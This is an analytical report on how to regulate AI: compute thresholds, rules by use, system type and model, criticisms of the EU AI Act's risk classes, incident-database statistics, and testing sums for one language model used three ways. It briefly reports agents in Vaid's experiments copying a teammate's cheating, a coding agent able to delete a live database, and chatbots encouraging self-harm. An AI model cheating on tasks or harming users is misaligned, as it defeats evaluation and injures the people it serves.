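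A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year could be matched next year by one that takes 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

Companies may also redesign a product to escape a technical rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one way of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.

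Rules for uses have a weakness too, because they depend on people disclosing the use. A fraudster who clones a voice won't register that use the way an employer can register a hiring program.

### Rules for kinds of system

Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, objects to giving every high-risk system the same package of duties, because different systems need different protections. A driverless lift has to be safe, but its passengers gain little from a fairness audit. Loan applicants need fair treatment and an explanation from a credit scorer, which cannot physically injure them. If each protection costs money, society can get the same benefit for less by requiring only the ones that suit the system. Park proposes five categories of system, the middle three of which are types of classifier.

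| Kind of system | Examples | Main aims of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Self-driving cars, surgical robots | Safety |
| Allocative | Hiring, admissions, credit scoring | Fairness and explanations |
| Punitive | Criminal sentencing, fraud detection | Accuracy and explanations |
| Cognitive | Medical imaging, face recognition | Accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Generative | Chatbots, image generators | Preventing infringement and misuse |

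Unlike punitive systems, allocative systems share out something scarce. If a city has 100 flats and 300 families apply, it must refuse 200 of them however good its software is. Better software changes only which families it refuses, so Park wants the system to be equally accurate for different groups. A court has no quota of convictions and could in principle avoid every wrongful one, so the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible.

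Real systems do not always fit the table's categories. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation, is closest to the punitive category. A regulator who looked only at its accuracy would have missed that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, which was one of the city's main problems with it. Clustering has no obvious place in the table.

A language model can belong to several categories, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or control a robot. Park would apply the rules for whichever task the system is performing. This is sensible, but it means the regulator still has to know the use.

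Regulators could also sort systems by how well people understand the inputs and how far they can foresee the effects, but a foreseeable harm can still be severe. A program that reads X-rays works from the same pictures as a radiologist, who can check whether it is using the right part of the lung. A self-driving car combines cameras with laser and sonar readings and meets an endless variety of scenes, so it would get more scrutiny. Robodebt would have received less scrutiny under this scheme, because its inputs were ordinary income figures and anyone could have foreseen that a wrong result would mean a false debt.

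### Rules for models

The strongest reason to regulate models directly is that some abilities are dangerous whatever the product is for. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger is the same whether its provider sells it as a tutor or a laboratory assistant. A person who wants the weapon will lie about their purpose, and prosecuting them after an attack can't undo the deaths.

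Wang and colleagues accept this argument for catastrophic harm. They draw an analogy with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and power stations directly because learning from accidents would be too dangerous. But they would allow technical rules only if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks.

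Less extreme harms can also justify rules on the tool itself. For example, anyone can cheaply produce large numbers of fake sexual images of real people. A law that orders websites to remove these images applies only after the victim has been hurt. Requiring a filter in the image generator could prevent some of them from being made, although people have found ways around such filters.

The model is only one place to intervene. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the whole "risk chain", which for a biological weapon runs from an intention to an idea, then to genetic data, a living organism, testing and release. Someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and skill, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous material. Like two human reviewers, these barriers protect people best when they fail for different reasons. A regulator should therefore ask which of them AI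 weakens. A capable model may defeat a law that relies on expertise being rare, but a law that controls materials may still work unless the model finds a recipe that uses uncontrolled ones.

Another argument for regulating models is that a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Park discussed a warning from Stanford researchers that widely shared models could become "single points of failure". He replied that the evidence for this came from computer security, where one attack may work on many identical systems, and that it was too early to extend the argument to bias or safety.

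More recent experiments by Vaid with teams of agents give some support to both sides. Models differed greatly in how readily they copied a teammate's cheating, so the choice of model can affect every product that uses it. But cheating spread on one programming problem and never appeared on another, so a single test would have been a poor guide to how a model behaves across tasks.

Cost is also a reason to place some duties on providers. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on one model, and testing for a certain flaw costs £20,000. If each company runs the test, they spend £40 million between them to learn the same thing. The provider could run it once, and unlike most of its customers, it could also retrain the model.

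This works only for flaws that appear in every setting. Testing the model could not have revealed that Jason Lemkin's coding agent had permission to delete a live database. Responsibility is also hard to divide when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product. Wang and colleagues expect courts to have trouble identifying whose change caused a harm, but they do not think this excuses the original provider, which still controls the core of the system.

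### Objections to risk classes

People who favour rules based on use may still object to fixed lists of risky uses. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) supports regulating AI by risk but argues that the EU AI Act often fails to do so, because it sets risk classes in advance without assessing each case or weighing a system's benefits against its risks.

Ignoring a system's benefits can lead to deaths, because delaying its use also does harm. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more breast cancers per 1,000 women. A country that screens a million women a year might miss about 1,400 more cancers at screening if it delayed similar software by a year, although some of those cancers would never have made anyone ill. Park makes a related complaint about the European Commission's original proposal. The Commission put the cost of compliance at 30.5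 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, plus up to €330,000 per firm for a quality management system, but did not put a value on the benefits.

Defenders of lists can answer that they are easy to apply and hard to dispute. With a list, a company can look up its duties before it writes any software. If it assessed its own case instead, it would have a strong incentive to find that the risk is low. The Act also leaves some room for individual assessment, through its exception for minor tasks and its requirement that each provider manage the particular risks of its system. These provisions answer the complaint about individual cases better than the one about benefits.

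Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, raises the separate problem that the outcomes of general-purpose AI may be too uncertain to rate in advance. Calculating a risk requires a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, and both may be missing for a new technology.

For many uses, though, regulators don't need the probabilities to choose a class. They can tell that years in prison are a serious loss without knowing a new sentencing program's error rate. Howell's objection is much stronger for a general assistant that millions of people will use in ways nobody has thought of. The best available approach for such an assistant may be to let a few people use it, watch what happens and then expand access, as regulators do with self-driving cars. This works only if the early harms are visible and small enough to put right.

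A third criticism is that AI is part of a complex system in which people constantly repurpose and combine tools. For example, a welfare office might buy a program to transcribe meetings. Staff might then use it for interviews with claimants, ask a chatbot to summarise the transcripts, and sort claims by the summaries. No single step looks like a decision to automate welfare, but a transcription error could now delay a claimant's rent money.

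In the EU, whoever gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This at least makes someone responsible. But the welfare office did not train either program and may not know how to test them, so the rule will achieve little unless the original suppliers have to share what they know.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, questions the whole approach of risk regulation, which she argues tends to fix a technology so that people can use it and neglects whether they should use it at all. She adds that risk regulation handles hard-to-measure harms poorly, can make political choices look technical, and usually does not compensate the people who get hurt.

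Both welfare cases support her argument. Some of Amsterdam's critics doubted that the city should screen applicants in this way at all. Robodebt's victims got their money back because people went to court. The EU's bans show that a risk-based law can sometimes prohibit a use, but people who have already been harmed still need appeals and compensation, which risk classes do not provide.

### What incident records can show

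The EU's classes depend on a system's intended purpose, so it would be useful to know how much harm happens within that purpose and how much comes from misuse. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Their labelling instructions distinguish the two kinds of harm, and count harm from a system's errors or bias as within its purpose if people were using it for what it was evidently meant to do. But the paper and its appendices do not report how many incidents were of each kind.

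They do report the type of risk. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43 per cent of the incidents, and failures and limitations of the systems for 13 per cent. These figures cannot replace the missing ones, because malice doesn't show whether a system was used as intended. Someone who makes a fake nude picture with an app designed for that acts maliciously but uses the app as its maker intended. A person who relies on a chatbot for something its instructions warn against may be misusing it without malice.

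The shares also depend heavily on which incidents researchers include. Allmendinger and colleagues looked more closely at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US financial regulator. In that group, the share for malicious actors and misuse fell to 8 per cent, and that for system failures rose to 30 per cent. One reason is that many reports of misuse do not name a company.

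MIT's *Incident overview* comes closer to testing the EU's classes. It used a language model to sort the reports in one of the same databases, and found that 5 per cent of the incidents would fall under the EU's bans and 26 per cent would be high-risk, which leaves about two-thirds outside the two strictest classes. Roughly half of the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos.

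The databases rely largely on news reports and submissions, which favour dramatic events, so they don't establish that the EU regulates the wrong uses. Newspapers are much more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a wrongly rejected job application. Even a complete list of incidents would leave out how often people used each kind of system without harm.

As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a raw count mixes up three things:

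recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records

Suppose 26 recorded incidents came from a million high-risk uses, and 69 came from a billion other uses. If people recorded the same share of incidents in both groups, the high-risk uses would cause about 377 times as many incidents per use, despite the smaller count. The real numbers of uses are mostly unknown. Mengesha and colleagues found that, for most kinds of harm, the data do not exist or companies do not publish them.

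It is unclear even what to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some entries describe many conversations, and the 12 entries stood for between 10,014 and 110,025. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold in a year, while the number of conversations grew at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of how the reports were written.

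Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the growth of a specific harm with the growth of the use that leads to it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes this comparison roughly, for advanced AI as a whole, and finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents. That is encouraging, although the paper's incident figures mix real injuries with blocked attempts and unproven lawsuits.

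An overall average can also hide a dangerous use that is getting worse. Suppose that in one year people use AI for a million benefit decisions, which cause 100 incidents, and for nine million harmless tasks. The average is 10 incidents per million uses. The next year, a million benefit decisions cause 150 incidents, and the number of harmless tasks rises to 29 million. The average halves to 5 per million, even though benefit decisions cause 50 per cent more incidents.

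### Combining the three

Each position is partly right, and regulators could combine them by using the kind of system to determine what evidence they can ask for and the setting to determine how much is enough. This approach is an inference from the arguments and cases in this report's sources, and no current law follows all of it.

| Kind of system | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Predicting or classifying | Rates of false positives and false negatives, overall and by group, and calibration |
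| Clustering | Whether similar groups appear in new data, and whether they help with the task |
| Language | How often statements are false, and whether the system abstains when it should |
| Goal-seeking | What the system has permission to do, what limits apply, and which actions someone can undo |

The wrong kind of evidence can be worse than none. A clustering program has no correct answers, so an accuracy figure for it would be meaningless. A high score for an agent's answers doesn't show whether the agent can empty a bank account.

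The amount of evidence should depend on what a mistake costs. The action threshold tells someone whether to act on one uncertain output. Deciding whether to use a system at all needs a limit on its overall error rate:

highest acceptable error rate = acceptable average loss per case / loss from one error

A regulator can then work out how much testing to require. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *n* gives

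*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

About 300 tests without an error are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To be as confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. If there are any errors, more tests are needed.

Rules for models would cover what the deployer cannot do. Only the provider can test for dangerous abilities before release, correct a flaw that affects every customer, and warn customers before the model changes.

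### One language model, three uses

Suppose a novelist, a welfare office and a company's accounts department all use the same language model. The sums below are invented, and a real regulator would have to justify its own.

| Use | Loss from one error | Acceptable average loss | Highest acceptable error rate | Tests needed, if none fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing fiction | None | Not needed | No limit | None |
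| Deciding benefit claims | £1,000 | £10 | 1% | About 300 |
| Making payments, no cap | £50,000 | £5 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| Making payments of up to £500 | £500 | £5 | 1% | About 300 |

A novelist wants a model to make things up, so there is no reason to measure how often it does. Rules for models still matter here, because someone could ask for working instructions for a weapon and say they were for a thriller.

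In the welfare office, the model writes text, but the office uses it as a classifier because each claim ends in a yes or a no. The office should therefore measure wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, using its own past claims for which experts have checked the correct decision. It also needs to check the model's written reasons against the file, in case they contain invented facts about the claimant.

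Three hundred tests would not be enough to show that the model treats everyone equally well. If one claimant in ten speaks little English, the sample includes only about 30 such people. Thirty correct decisions show only that the error rate for this group is probably below 10 per cent. To show that the group also meets the 1 per cent limit, the office would need to test about 3,000 claims or deliberately include more claimants who speak little English.

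The office should provide explanations and appeals even if the model tests well. A family that the model wrongly refuses loses its income, however rare such mistakes are, and the £1,000 in the table is a guess at how much that harms the family.

The payments agent is a goal-seeking system, and what it is allowed to do matters more than what it writes. Without a cap on payments, the company needs about 30,000 successful tests. Those tests would mainly measure ordinary mistakes, whereas a fraudster can keep rewriting a fake invoice until the agent accepts one. Capping each payment at £500 cuts the largest possible loss from one error by a factor of 100 and reduces the number of tests needed.

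The cap is not enough by itself, because 100 wrong payments of £500 add up to £50,000. The company should also limit the daily total and have a person approve each new payee. The bank's software should enforce these limits, so that they apply whatever the model does.

All of these tests go out of date if the provider replaces the model. The welfare office would have to rerun its 3,000 claims before trusting the new version, which it can do only if the provider gives notice and keeps the old version running in the meantime. The office cannot make the provider do this, but a rule for model providers could require it.
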